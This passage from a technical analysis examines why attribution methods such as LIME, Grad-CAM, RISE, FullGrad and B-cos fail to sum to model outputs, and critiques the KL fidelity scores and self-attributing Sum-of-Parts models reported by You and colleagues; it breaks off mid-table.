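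Many linear fits also include an intercept, a constant that belongs to no feature. The formula of Ribeiro and colleagues has none, but Lundberg and Lee include one when they restate the method. Summing the feature scores leaves out the intercept, just as it leaves out φ₀ in SHAP. Adding the intercept gives the linear model's prediction for the input, which is not necessarily closer to the original model's output. In the example with two patches, an equally weighted fit with an intercept gives each patch a score of 2 and the intercept a value of −1. The scores alone sum to 4, which is correct, and adding the intercept gives 3.

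The penalty Ω also introduces error. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to limit an explanation to K features, ten in their image examples, so that people can understand it. Every other feature gets a score of zero, whatever its real contribution. They also acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, and suggest measuring and reporting the fit on the masked copies.

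All this assumes that LIME explains logits, but by default the function f that it explains is the class probability. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses fitting logits instead. This seems more natural for a linear model, whose output can be any real number, but the scores then describe changes in the logits, which are further removed from the final decision than probabilities. Logits are the right target for the KL fidelity score, for the reasons given in the discussion of the second softmax.

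### Maps without a fixed total

The heatmaps of Grad-CAM and RISE show where in a picture the evidence for a class lies, and nothing in their definitions makes the values add up to the output. Grad-CAM, introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), works on convolutional networks, whose inner layers produce feature maps, coarse grids that record where a visual pattern occurs. *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019) states the method in two equations:

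αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

I = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

Here y is the logit of the class, Aₖ is the k-th feature map of the last convolutional layer, and N is the number of cells in the grid. The first equation averages the gradients over each map to get that map's weight. The second adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero.

In one type of network, Grad-CAM's scores would add up to the logit if the method did not apply a ReLU. Grad-CAM generalizes an older method, CAM, which requires a network that averages each final feature map into a single number and computes each logit as a weighted sum of these averages. The appendix of *Grad-CAM* shows that αₖ then equals the network's own weight for the map, up to a factor of 1/N. The weighted maps, summed over all the cells, therefore equal the logit, apart from any bias in the last layer. In other networks, the gradients differ from cell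 to cell and further nonlinear layers may follow, so the total need not equal the logit.

Setting negative values to zero then raises the totals, especially for unlikely classes, where much of the evidence is negative. Suppose the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −6 for rabbit, and the rabbit's map has four cells with values 1, −3, −2 and −2. After the ReLU, its total is 1 instead of −6. If the other two totals are exact, the score is 0.04 nats. With 998 classes like rabbit, as there could be in ImageNet, the score is 3.5 nats. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM produced no map for some samples because all the values were negative, and modifies the method to avoid this.

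Resizing the map also changes the total. Software usually stretches the coarse grid to the size of the picture. Going from 14 by 14 cells to 224 by 224 pixels multiplies the number of values by 256, and the total by roughly the same factor. For the photograph with logits 4, 2 and 0, sums that were perfect before resizing would score about 76 nats afterward.

For RISE, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the score of a pixel λ as

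S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

I ⊙ M is the picture I under a random mask M, and M(λ) = 1 means that pixel λ is visible. The pixel's score is the model's average output over the masks that leave it visible. Petsiuk and colleagues estimate this score by multiplying each mask by the model's output for the masked picture, adding up the results, and dividing by the number of masks times the average mask value. Because they stretch small random grids to the size of the picture, the masks have soft edges and values between 0 and 1. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the score is an exact average only if we ignore this stretching.

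Each score is an average of the model's outputs, so the scores need not add up to the prediction. If the model gave 0.9 under every mask, each pixel or patch would score 0.9, and the total would be about 45,000 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and 176 for a grid of 14 by 14 patches. Dividing the total by the number of pixels or patches removes this dependence on resolution, but the result is roughly the model's average output on masked pictures, which can be far from its output on the full picture.

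The scale of RISE scores varies between versions of the method. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies RISE with 4,000 masks to images of industrial products and gives a formula that doesn't divide by the average mask value. If the masks leave half of the picture visible on average, omitting this division halves every score, which changes the KL fidelity score but not the ranking of the pixels.

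### Exact decompositions altered for display

FullGrad starts from an equation that needs no baseline. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that for a network with ReLU units

f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b

The first term multiplies each input value by its gradient. The second does the same for the biases b, the constants that the network adds at each neuron. With both terms, the scores sum exactly to the logit. The biases include the running averages that many networks use to normalize their layers. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these are often much larger than the explicit biases. Networks with other activation functions need further bias terms to account for what the gradients don't explain.

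For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, FullGrad's scores add up to the output of 1 only if the bias terms are included. The gradient with respect to x is zero, so the input term contributes nothing, and the whole output comes from the bias outside the ReLU. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 attributes the same 1 to x, so its score for x equals the output without a bias term.

Srinivas and Fleuret include the biases because scores for the inputs alone can't have both properties they want. The first is completeness, in a broad sense that also covers differences from a baseline. The second is that scores should stay the same wherever the model follows the same linear formula. In one of their examples, the output is 3x₁ + x₂ when both inputs exceed 1, and x₁ + 3x₂ when neither does. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the inputs scores of 10 and 6 at (4, 4), but 2.5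 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The scores add up to the correct outputs, 16 and 6, but x₁ scores higher at the first point and x₂ at the second, even though the output is 3x₁ + x₂ at both.

The heatmap that FullGrad displays no longer adds up exactly to the model's output. To make it, Srinivas and Fleuret take the absolute value of each component map, rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, enlarge it to the size of the image and add up the results. This discards the signs and the scale, and the total grows with the number of maps. In VGG-16, one of the networks they use, the convolutional layers have 4,224 channels, each with its own map. The heatmap also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, because they have no position in the image.

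They chose this processing because it did well in tests that remove pixels and record the effect. In another test, which turns a handwritten 8 into a 3 by erasing pixels, a version that kept the signs did better. They describe the heatmap as approximate and say that summing over all positions without the processing recovers the exact output.

B-cos networks, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, have an exact sum because of their architecture. You and colleagues test a vision transformer in which B-cos transformations replace the ordinary linear ones. A B-cos transformation multiplies its input by a set of weights and then scales each result according to how closely the weights align with the input. For one given input these scaling factors are fixed numbers, so the transformation acts as an ordinary matrix. A network made only of such steps, without biases, acts on that input as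 the product of its matrices, W(x), and the logit of class c is

f_c(x) = Σᵢ W_cᵢ(x) · xᵢ

Each product in this sum is the attribution score of one input value, and the scores add up to the logit with no baseline needed. A KL fidelity score above zero, such as the one You et al. report for B-cos, must therefore come from something outside this equation. Biases that differ between classes would produce one, as would rescaling the scores for display or comparing them with a different model's logits.

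### Interactions between features

Interactions between features do not prevent a perfect fidelity score of zero. Separate attributions can't express how features work together, but they only have to add up to one total for each class, and one number per feature can always do that. For example, dividing the logits 4, 2 and 0 equally among four patches gives each patch 1, 0.5 and 0, which earns a perfect score whatever the network computes internally.

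Methods that divide the effect of an interaction differently can still produce scores with the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, while the Shapley value assigns one half to each. They call preferring one method over the other "somewhat subjective", and the sum is no basis for choosing because it is 1 in both cases. Interactions become an obstacle only when the same scores must also match the output on parts of the input, as in the impossibility theorems of *Sum-of-Parts*.

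In the example with ears and face, the interaction made LIME's scores fall short only because the regression had to fit four pictures at once. Scores of 2 and 2 would have matched the complete picture.

### Which causes can be repaired

Subtracting the residual from the summed scores would make any attribution match the prediction exactly, but only by copying the model's output into the explanation. Adding a missing term is legitimate when that term is part of the method's own equation, like the baseline logits in Integrated Gradients or the biases in FullGrad.

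| Method | What the scores sum to | Repair | Error left after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Logits minus baseline logits | Add the baseline logits and use enough steps | Small numerical error |
| DeepLIFT | Logits minus reference logits | Add the reference logits | None |
| SHAP | Logits minus average logits | Add φ₀ | Sampling error, unless the fit fixes the total |
| LIME | Surrogate's prediction minus its intercept | Fit to logits and add the intercept | Misfit at the input |
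| Grad-CAM | Positive evidence, on a scale set by the resolution | Drop the ReLU and the resizing | None in CAM-type networks if biases are added, otherwise unknown |
| RISE | Roughly the average output on masked pictures times the number of pixels | Divide by the number of pixels | Gap between masked and full pictures |
| FullGrad | No fixed quantity, once processed for display | Use the unprocessed terms, with all biases | None |
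| B-cos | Logits, up to any biases | Use the unprocessed scores and add the biases | None |

For methods with a baseline, a second test checks whether adding the baseline output to the summed scores is enough to reproduce the prediction. DFKI lists completeness tests that compare the sum of the scores with the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, and suggests their relative deviation as a softer criterion than an exact match. If the sum matches this difference but the KL fidelity score is poor, the only fault is that the sum leaves out the baseline output. If they don't match for Integrated Gradients, doubling the number of steps should shrink the gap, and a gap that stays the same suggests a mistake in the code.

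LIME is the clearest case of a real misfit between explanation and model. It approximates the classifier near the input with a linear model, so if an error remains after fitting to logits and adding the intercept, the approximation is wrong at the input itself. A poor score for RISE is weaker evidence against the method, because its values measure how high the output is on average when a pixel is visible. Each value can be accurate even though their sum is meaningless. Grad-CAM's scale and lack of negative values are likewise weaker evidence against it, but outside CAM-type networks it also averages gradients that vary across the image, and rescaling cannot recover the information this loses.

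## Reading the published scores

You et al. report KL fidelity scores for eleven post-hoc methods on up to three tasks. On ImageNet, the methods explain a Vision Transformer, a network that reads a picture as a sequence of patches. On MultiRC, they explain BERT, a language model that here judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct. The features are tokens (words or pieces of words). On CosmoGrid, the regression task with maps of the universe's mass, they explain a convolutional network.

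The table lists the methods from best to worst on ImageNet. AGI, MFABA and AMPE are newer gradient methods.

| Method | ImageNet | MultiRC | CosmoGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.015 ± 0.006 | 1.628 ± 0.283 | 0.100 ± 0.000 |
| RISE | 0.884 ± 0.533 | 2.771 ± 0.231 | 0.100 ± 0.000 |
| LIME | 3.866 ± 0.244 | 1.550 ± 0.271 | 0.100 ± 0.000 |
| AGI | 5.416 ± 0.549 | 1.665 ± 0.254 | 1.665 ± 0.254 |
| MFABA | 6.674 ± 0.166 | 1.690 ± 0.267 | 1.690 ± 0.267 |
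| Integrated Gradients | 7.161 ± 0.212 | 1.921 ± 0.276 | 0.100 ± 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 10.406 ± 1.098 | 1.697 ± 0.277 | 1.697 ± 0.277 |
| Archipelago | 10.850 ± 0.354 | 1.684 ± 0.277 | 1.684 ± 0.277 |
| B-cos | 13.372 ± 0.373 | – | – |
| FullGrad | 13.567 ± 0.158 | 1.921 ± 0.277 | 1.921 ± 0.277 |
| AMPE | 13.671 ± 0.326 | 2.532 ± 0.493 | 2.532 ± 0.493 |

*Sum-of-Parts* concludes in a caption that post-hoc methods are "not able to achieve fidelity of 0". This is too strong, since a complete method reaches zero once the baseline logits are added back. Taking every non-zero score as a sign of unfaithfulness also puts scores of 0.015 and 13.671 in the same category, although the second is about 900 times the first.

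Raising *e* to the power of minus the score makes these differences easier to picture, because it gives the typical ratio of the explanation's probability for a class to the model's own. This typical ratio is a geometric mean that gives more weight to likely classes. On ImageNet it is 0.985 for SHAP, 0.021 for LIME and about one in 870,000 for AMPE.

Some methods were scored using few forward passes. The model that You and colleagues propose makes up to 20 passes per input, one for each group of features, and they apply the same limit to every method with an adjustable number of passes. That is very few for RISE, which used 4,000 masks in the audit of industrial inspection. The number of passes isn't adjustable in Archipelago. Its pairwise tests would take 19,110 passes for 196 patches, but it still scores far worse than SHAP.

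The caption doesn't give the unit of the scores or the meaning of the "±". The gap between SHAP and LIME on ImageNet is large enough that this hardly matters. The order of B-cos, FullGrad and AMPE is much less certain, because their ranges overlap.

### Worse than a map of zeros

An empty attribution, which sets every attribution score to zero, can score at most 6.91 nats on ImageNet and 0.69 on MultiRC, which has two classes. If the published scores are in nats, six of the eleven methods exceed the limit for ImageNet, and all ten methods with a MultiRC score exceed the limit for MultiRC. In these 16 of 21 cases, an empty attribution would have come closer to the model's probabilities.

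This result doesn't depend much on the unit. In bits, the ceilings are 9.97 for ImageNet and 1 for MultiRC. Integrated Gradients then drops below the ceiling on ImageNet, but the other five methods there and all ten on MultiRC still score above the ceilings. PyTorch's default averaging can't explain the high values, because it makes scores too small. Reversing the divergence could explain them, since the empty attribution would then have no ceiling, but the paper's formula puts the model's probabilities first.

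The true reference value is lower than the ceiling by the mean entropy of the model's predictions. MFABA, at 6.674, would also score worse than the empty attribution if that entropy were above 0.23 nats. The difference could be larger on MultiRC, where BERT gets 32 per cent of its judgements wrong. If BERT gave its chosen answer a probability of 0.68 every time, to match its accuracy, an empty attribution would score only 0.07, and LIME, which has the best score in that column, would be more than 20 times worse. If BERT is more confident than it is accurate, the reference value is closer to 0.69.

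Sums that have nothing to do with the prediction can produce scores like these. If a 1,000-class model is certain of its answer and the sum for each class is drawn at random from a normal distribution, the average score is about 7.4 with a standard deviation of 1, about 11 with 3, and nearly 14 with 4. The six ImageNet scores above the ceiling run from 7.161 to 13.671. With two classes, sums that favour the model's answer half the time and the other answer the rest of the time, always by a margin of 3, give an average score of 1.55, the same as LIME's on MultiRC.

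Good sums on too large a scale can also score this badly, as in the tenfold example, which scored 2.54 nats. To separate the two cases, one could multiply all of a method's scores, for every class and input, by a single constant of zero or more, chosen to give the lowest KL fidelity score. The result can't be worse than an empty attribution's, because the constant can be zero.

For the cat photograph with logits 4, 2 and 0, attribution sums of 40, 20 and 0 score 2.54, and multiplying them by 0.1 brings the score to a perfect zero. Sums of 0, 2 and 4 rank the classes backwards, so the best constant to multiply them by is zero, which gives 0.658, the same score as an empty attribution. The published averages don't show which of these cases is closer to AMPE or FullGrad. A very high score is therefore evidence that the sums are on the wrong scale for the softmax, but it may not be evidence that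 the method has found the wrong features.

### Odd values on ImageNet

Four of the ImageNet scores are hard to reconcile with how the methods work. The explanations here are inferences from the formula and the set-up. Confirming them would require checking the ImageNet fidelity script that You and colleagues list in their repository.

SHAP's score of 0.015 is about what one would expect from a version that, like Kernel SHAP, forces the attributions for each class to sum to the logit minus the model's average output, φ₀. For example, if the model gives its top class a probability of 0.9, and the sum for that class falls 0.5 short of its logit while the other sums are exact, the score is 0.013. Such a version can therefore score near zero even if its attributions for individual patches are inaccurate, as long as the average output differs little between the relevant classes.

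The same omission may explain why SHAP does so much worse on MultiRC. Suppose BERT's logit for "incorrect" is 3 above its logit for "correct" on a real passage, but 4 above it when the text is blanked out. The attribution scores then sum to a gap of 1 in favor of "correct". The explanation gives "incorrect" a probability of 0.27, while the model gives it 0.95. The fidelity score is therefore 1.08 nats, even though the attribution is complete.

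Integrated Gradients is also complete when run with enough steps, so with a similar baseline it should have scored about as well as SHAP. Its score of 7.161 is nearly 500 times higher, too large a difference for the missing baseline to explain. A more likely cause is that the method was run with a single step, which may be what You and colleagues mean when they count one forward pass for gradient methods. Explaining probabilities instead of logits would also push the score towards the ceiling. Rerunning the method on the logits with 100 steps would show whether the published value reflects Integrated Gradients itself or only the single-step shortcut.

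RISE's score of 0.884, by contrast, looks too good for a plain sum. Suppose the top class's logit exceeds the runner-up's by 1 on the average masked picture. Summing over 196 patches increases that gap to 196. If the model gives the runner-up a probability of 0.05 and the top class the rest, the score for that picture is 9.6 nats. You et al. write that they simply add all the scores "for most post-hoc baselines", but they don't name the exceptions. RISE may be one of them, perhaps with its total divided by the number of patches.

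The score for B-cos is the strangest, since its contributions add up to the logits by construction, apart from any biases. Yet a score of 13.372 means that the probability the explanation gives a class is typically about 1/640,000 of the model's. You et al. ran B-cos on its own version of the Vision Transformer, while the other ten methods explained the standard one. One possible cause of the score is that the script compared the sums from one network with the probabilities of the other. If so, the score would not measure the fidelity of B-cos.

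Even such a mix-up probably wouldn't give a score of 13.372 if both networks worked well, because they would usually recognize the same object. There is some evidence that the B-cos network did not work well. When You and colleagues kept only each method's top-ranked fifth of the patches, the B-cos network misclassified 95 per cent of the pictures, compared with 31 to 73 per cent for the standard network with the other methods. The B-cos network may perform poorly on masked pictures, or something may have gone wrong in preparing its inputs. But bad inputs alone can't explain the fidelity score, because a B-cos network's contributions match its own logits for any input.

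### The CosmoGrid column

The CosmoGrid scores would be hard to interpret even if they were correct. The extra softmax turns estimates of 0.3 and 0.8, for example, into 0.38 and 0.62, which are not the probabilities of anything. An empty attribution would score 0.03 on such a map.

The figures themselves are also suspect. LIME, SHAP, RISE and Integrated Gradients all score 0.100 ± 0.000. The other six methods have the same scores, to the third decimal, and the same error bars as on MultiRC. Two different networks on unrelated data would not produce six matches by chance.

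An earlier version of the paper has a separate table for each dataset, and both the CosmoGrid and MultiRC tables list RISE twice. The first four rows of the CosmoGrid table are LIME, SHAP, RISE and Integrated Gradients, all at 0.100. Every later row matches the MultiRC table except the second RISE row, which is also 0.100. It looks as though someone used the MultiRC table as a template and replaced only part of it. The copying could also have gone the other way, in which case six of the MultiRC scores are wrong.

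The methods may all score 0.100 because each produced a single map and the script copied it to both outputs, which would give every method the score of an empty attribution. But a score of 0.100 would require the two outputs to differ by about 0.94, and estimates near 0.3 and 0.8 differ by only about 0.5. An unreplaced placeholder would explain the figures just as well.

The published version doesn't correct any of this. The copy that You and colleagues deposited with the US National Science Foundation carries the conference proceedings notice and has the same entries throughout. The repository's front page doesn't help either, because it lists a fidelity evaluation only for ImageNet, accuracy and purity (a measure of how well the selected regions match known structures) for CosmoGrid, and nothing for MultiRC.

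Readers should disregard the CosmoGrid column. On MultiRC, the scores for LIME, SHAP, RISE and Integrated Gradients are safer than the rest because they don't also appear in the CosmoGrid column. All four are above 0.69, so the finding that methods score worse than an empty attribution on MultiRC doesn't depend on the six doubtful entries. The ImageNet column is the most dependable because it hasn't changed since an earlier version of the paper, which reported fidelity only for ImageNet, and none of its values appear elsewhere in the table. But it comes from a single set of experiments, almost all on one network, so readers can't tell from it how much of a score is due to the method and how much to the model.

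### Comparison with insertion and deletion

You et al. also ran two masking tests on ImageNet. Insertion adds the patches that a method ranks highest to a blank picture and measures how quickly the model's probability rises. Deletion removes the highest-ranked patches first and measures how quickly the probability falls. Each test's score is the area under the probability curve, which should be large for insertion and small for deletion.

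They applied these tests to modified versions of the methods, not the originals. They first turned each method into a predictor that sees only the top 20 per cent of patches, then grew or shrank that group in steps of 10 per cent of the picture. They also expressed the probabilities relative to the full picture's probability, and in the deletion test they scored every wrong prediction as 1, the worst value.

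| Method | KL fidelity score | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.015 | 0.878 | 0.421 |
| RISE | 0.884 | 0.635 | 0.708 |
| LIME | 3.866 | 0.859 | 0.476 |
| AGI | 5.416 | 0.781 | 0.509 |
| MFABA | 6.674 | 0.720 | 0.547 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.161 | 0.661 | 0.664 |
| Grad-CAM | 10.406 | 0.817 | 0.416 |
| Archipelago | 10.850 | 0.719 | 0.548 |
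| B-cos | 13.372 | 0.308 | 0.339 |
| FullGrad | 13.567 | 0.805 | 0.430 |
| AMPE | 13.671 | 0.723 | 0.581 |

The KL fidelity ranking barely agrees with the insertion and deletion rankings. Its rank correlation is 0.27 with insertion and −0.10 with deletion, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. With only eleven methods, neither correlation is distinguishable from chance. Leaving out RISE raises the correlation with insertion to 0.49, which is still weak evidence of agreement.

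RISE has the second-best KL fidelity score but comes tenth on insertion and last on deletion. FullGrad has the second-worst KL fidelity score but comes fourth on both masking tests. FullGrad's top patches also overlap most with the outlined objects in the pictures, and RISE's overlap least. That comparison measures plausibility more than faithfulness, however.

This disagreement is expected because the masking tests use only the order of the patches, while the KL fidelity score uses only the totals. RISE could get the total for each class roughly right and still do poorly at identifying which patches matter, especially with 20 masks.

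You et al. say that perturbation methods such as SHAP and LIME do better than gradient methods on insertion and deletion. This is true of SHAP and LIME on insertion. On deletion, Grad-CAM does slightly better than SHAP, and both Grad-CAM and FullGrad do better than LIME. RISE, another perturbation method, does worse than every gradient method on both tests.

The masking results also vary with the set-up. When You et al. filled the hidden patches with a random colour from the picture instead of black, LIME's insertion rank fell from second to sixth of the eleven methods. On MultiRC, RISE has the best insertion result of the ten post-hoc methods but the worst KL fidelity score, the reverse of its pattern on ImageNet.

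On CosmoGrid, each of the ten post-hoc methods has identical insertion and deletion results. This would happen if both tests ran through the same sets of pixels in opposite orders, but it could also be another copying error. Either way, these results can't help check the fidelity scores in the CosmoGrid column.

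## Models that score zero by construction

You and colleagues publish no fidelity scores for self-attributing neural networks, because the result follows from the design. For one class, they define the output of such a network as

f(x) = Σ θ(x)ᵢ · h(x_Gᵢ)

Here Gᵢ is a group of features, x_Gᵢ is the part of the input that lies in the group, h turns that part into a number, and θ(x)ᵢ is the weight of that number. A group can be a single pixel or hundreds of them, and groups can overlap. The attribution score of a group is its whole term in the sum, αᵢ = θ(x)ᵢ · h(x_Gᵢ). The proof that the KL fidelity score is zero takes two lines:

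Σ αᵢ = Σ θ(x)ᵢ · h(x_Gᵢ) = f(x)

KL( softmax(f(x)) ‖ softmax(Σ αᵢ) ) = KL( softmax(f(x)) ‖ softmax(f(x)) ) = 0

The definition of a self-attributing network is so broad that any classifier satisfies it with one group that contains the whole input and has a weight of 1. Each class then has only one attribution score, the logit itself, which explains nothing. The value of a self-attributing network therefore depends on how small its groups are and how it selects them.

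### Earlier self-attributing networks

A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. Researchers have used it mainly on tables of data. A model for loan applications, for example, might have one network for income and another for age. Because each network receives a single feature, the model can't represent features that matter only in combination. BagNet, a convolutional network for images, uses larger groups of features, computing its output from fixed patches of the picture.

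FRESH, a method for text, ranks tokens by the attention weights of a language model that processes the full text. A second model then predicts the class from the top-ranked tokens alone. FRESH has only one group, so the attribution score for each class is the second model's logit for that class.

The predictors that You and colleagues made from post-hoc methods for the masking tests are built the same way, as self-attributing networks, so they also score zero. Converting RISE lowers its KL fidelity score on ImageNet from 0.884 to a perfect zero, but the resulting predictor misclassifies 73 per cent of the pictures, compared with 10 per cent for the backbone on complete pictures.

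### How Sum-of-Parts makes a prediction

Sum-of-Parts builds a network with several groups around an existing model, which for ImageNet is the standard Vision Transformer. A prediction takes four steps:

1. The group generator forms up to 20 groups of patches. It uses a copy of the backbone's earlier layers to turn each patch into a list of numbers, and an attention layer to give every patch a weight for each group. The 20 per cent of patches with the highest weights, about 39 of the 196, form the group.
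2. The backbone runs once on each group, with all the other patches blacked out, and returns logits for every class.
3. The group selector gives each group a weight for each class. It compares the backbone's internal representation of the masked picture with a set of numbers that represents the class, initially taken from the backbone's last layer. A function called sparsemax turns the results into weights that add up to 1, many of them exactly zero.
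4. For each class, the network multiplies the groups' logits by their weights and adds up the products.

You et al. train the generator and the selector on class labels alone, without object locations, and keep the backbone frozen. A small change in an attention weight usually leaves the top 20 per cent of patches unchanged, so the selection gives the generator no useful gradient. During training, they therefore multiply each group's logits by the attention on its selected patches minus the attention on the rest. If the selected patches hold 80 per cent of the attention, this factor is 0.6. If the model also applies the factor when making predictions, the attribution scores must include it for their sums to match the output.

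On ImageNet-S, accuracy stopped improving at five groups. With two groups, the error was 6 percentage points higher than with five.

Suppose the photograph of the cat yields two groups, one covering the head and one covering the body:

| | Cat | Dog | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head: backbone's logit | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Head: weight | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Head: attribution score** | **3.75** | **0.5** | **0** |
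| Body: backbone's logit | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Body: weight | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Body: attribution score** | **0.25** | **1.5** | **0** |
| **Output** | **4** | **2** | **0** |

The attribution scores add up to 4, 2 and 0, which are the network's logits, so the KL fidelity score is zero.

This result holds for the attribution scores but not for the weights, which are what You and colleagues report in their study of cosmology. They find, for example, that voids (regions with little matter) contribute 50.7 per cent on average to the prediction of the average density of matter. In the cat example, the body has half the weight for dog but supplies three quarters of the dog logit. The weights sum to 1 for every class, so using them as the attribution would give the same KL fidelity score as an empty attribution.

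### What the zero is worth

Nauta and colleagues would not report this zero, because a model that is explainable by design is its own explanation and there is no second output to compare it with. They call fidelity "not applicable for transparent boxes" and recommend measuring how well such a model does its task, for example by its accuracy.

You et al. treat the zero score as a guarantee that post-hoc methods lack. This is reasonable because the network computes each attribution score on the way to its output. If the weights stay fixed, removing the head's term lowers the cat logit by exactly 3.75. The backbone's logit of 5 for the head also can't depend on any patch outside the head. Dividing the final logits equally among all the patches would give the same perfect score, but it wouldn't support either of these statements.

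The guarantee comes from the architecture, however, and the score adds no evidence for it. A network with one group containing the whole picture also scores zero. Nauta and colleagues are therefore right to keep such models out of a fidelity ranking. The calculation is still useful for testing code, because a score clearly above zero means that a term is missing from the sum. In practice the two papers are closer than this suggests. You and colleagues cite the survey as a reason to judge self-attributing networks on performance first, and their main table reports errors:

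| Model | ImageNet-S, error rate | MultiRC, error rate | CosmoGrid, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 0.097 | 0.318 | 0.009 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 | 0.366 | 0.025 |
| SHAP, converted | 0.306 | 0.455 | 0.028 |
| BagNet | 0.501 | – | – |
| FRESH | 0.537 | 0.386 | – |

Sum-of-Parts has the lowest error of the self-attributing networks on all three tasks, tied with converted RISE on MultiRC. The FRESH result on ImageNet-S comes from a simplified version that passes the selected patches to the frozen backbone instead of training a second model on them.

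*Sum-of-Parts Models*, a 2023 paper by You, Qu and colleagues, reported a much smaller loss of accuracy for an earlier version. That version classified 88.8 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 91.6 per cent for its backbone. Its masks could take values between 0 and 1, so they could dim a patch instead of blacking it out. The later version uses only 0 and 1, because a dimmed patch still passes information to the backbone. The new masks probably don't explain the whole drop. The error of FRESH rose from 14 to 54 per cent between the two papers, which suggests that other parts of the set-up changed as well.

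The gap between 0.267 and 0.097 also shows that Sum-of-Parts and its backbone are different models, since the backbone is right and Sum-of-Parts is wrong on at least 17 per cent of the pictures. Yet the fidelity comparison scores post-hoc methods against the backbone's output and Sum-of-Parts against its own.

Suppose the backbone's logits for the full photograph of the cat are 6, 1 and 0. The Sum-of-Parts attribution, whose sums are 4, 2 and 0, then scores 0.109 nats against the backbone instead of zero. You et al. don't report this comparison for their test pictures, but their error rates allow a rough lower limit on the average divergence. Where the two models disagree, Sum-of-Parts can give the backbone's answer a probability of at most one half. If the backbone gives that answer 0.9, the divergence for the picture is at least 0.37 nats. With 17 per cent of such pictures, the average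 over the whole test set is at least 0.06. As an explanation of the backbone, Sum-of-Parts would then score about four times worse than SHAP, which scores 0.015, although it could still beat the other post-hoc methods.

Nauta and colleagues recommend comparing the outputs of the explanation and the model when they are different predictors, because two predictors with similar accuracy can fail on different inputs. How much the difference matters depends on the purpose. If Sum-of-Parts replaces the backbone, it explains the model people are using, though that model makes more errors, but people who keep the backbone and want to understand it get an explanation of a different model.

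### How the choice of groups can carry the answer

Scores that sum exactly to a network's output can still mislead readers about that network. In the 2023 version, the backbone computes each group's logits from that group alone, but the generator uses the whole picture to form the groups, and sparsemax sets each group's weight by comparing it with the others. These two steps weaken the argument on DebugML, a blog that presents this version, that each group's score is faithful to its contribution because the group's prediction depends only on that group.

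In the cat example, if the selector had given the body a weight of 0.75 for cat and 1 for dog, and the head the remaining 0.25 for cat and 0 for dog, the logits would be 2 for cat and 3 for dog, and the network would answer "dog". The sum would still be exact. It would correctly show that the body added 3 to the dog logit, but not why the selector weighted the body so heavily or why the generator formed these two groups. A strip of grass in the background could have determined which patches went into the groups, and therefore the answer, but its attribution score would be zero because it belonged to neither group.

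Sum-of-Parts limits what the weights can do. They can't be negative and they add up to 1, so the final logit for a class must lie between the lowest and highest logits the backbone gives it across the groups. In the example, the range is 1 to 5 for cat and 1 to 3 for dog, so either class could still have the higher logit. The general definition has no such limit. If h returned 1 for every group, the weights θ(x) alone could determine the class. The sum would still be exact, but the contents of the groups would have no effect on the answer.

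Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that training can produce something very similar. They study methods that jointly train a selector network, which picks a few features of each input, and a predictor network, which predicts the class from those features. One such method, L2X, reached 96.0 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from a single pixel per image. No pixel's value contains that much information. The selector had used the whole image to identify the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, which the predictor had learned to decode.

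Jethani and colleagues prove that such a code can be the best solution to the training problem. The proof assumes that the input fully determines the class, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that training penalizes each additional feature. Under these assumptions, the optimal selector never picks more than one feature. L2X also fits the definition of a self-attributing network, with one group and a weight of 1, so its KL fidelity score is zero even when the group is a single meaningless pixel.

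Jethani and colleagues detect such codes by training a separate model, EVAL-X, on inputs in which each feature is hidden at random with a probability of one half. The hiding does not depend on the class, so EVAL-X has no code to learn. EVAL-X identifies 11.4 per cent of the digits from the pixels that L2X selected, which is little better than guessing.

Joint training also tends to omit features that only determine which other features matter, such as the strip of grass in the cat example. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal value means a heart scan is the better guide to a patient's risk of death, while a normal value may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use the troponin value to pick the right scan and then leave troponin out of the explanation. In simulated data with a switching feature of this kind, the jointly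 trained methods selected that feature only 24 to 62 per cent of the time, although it mattered for every input.

Sum-of-Parts is better protected than L2X because its backbone is frozen and can't learn a code. Jethani and colleagues recommend a similar separation, and their method, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections. On MNIST, EVAL-X identifies 86.7 per cent of the digits from REAL-X's selections. But in Sum-of-Parts the group selector, which sets the weights, still trains together with the generator, and Jethani and colleagues warn that the learned weights of a linear explanation can encode the answer just as a choice of features can.

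Another risk is that the frozen backbone, which was trained on complete pictures, may not respond reliably when four fifths of a picture are black. The generator might find masks that push the backbone towards the right class for reasons unrelated to the visible patches. You et al. answer that vision transformers mostly keep their predictions when parts of a picture are blacked out. This makes the problem less likely, but it doesn't test the particular masks the generator learns to produce.

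### Testing whether the masks reveal the label

You and colleagues did test whether the masks contain the label. They trained new classifiers, called probes, to predict the class of a picture from the masks alone, without any of its pixels. With 1,000 classes, guessing is right 0.1 per cent of the time. The table gives the accuracy of three kinds of probe, in per cent, for some of the methods:

| Source of the masks | Convolutional probe | Linear probe | Vision Transformer probe |
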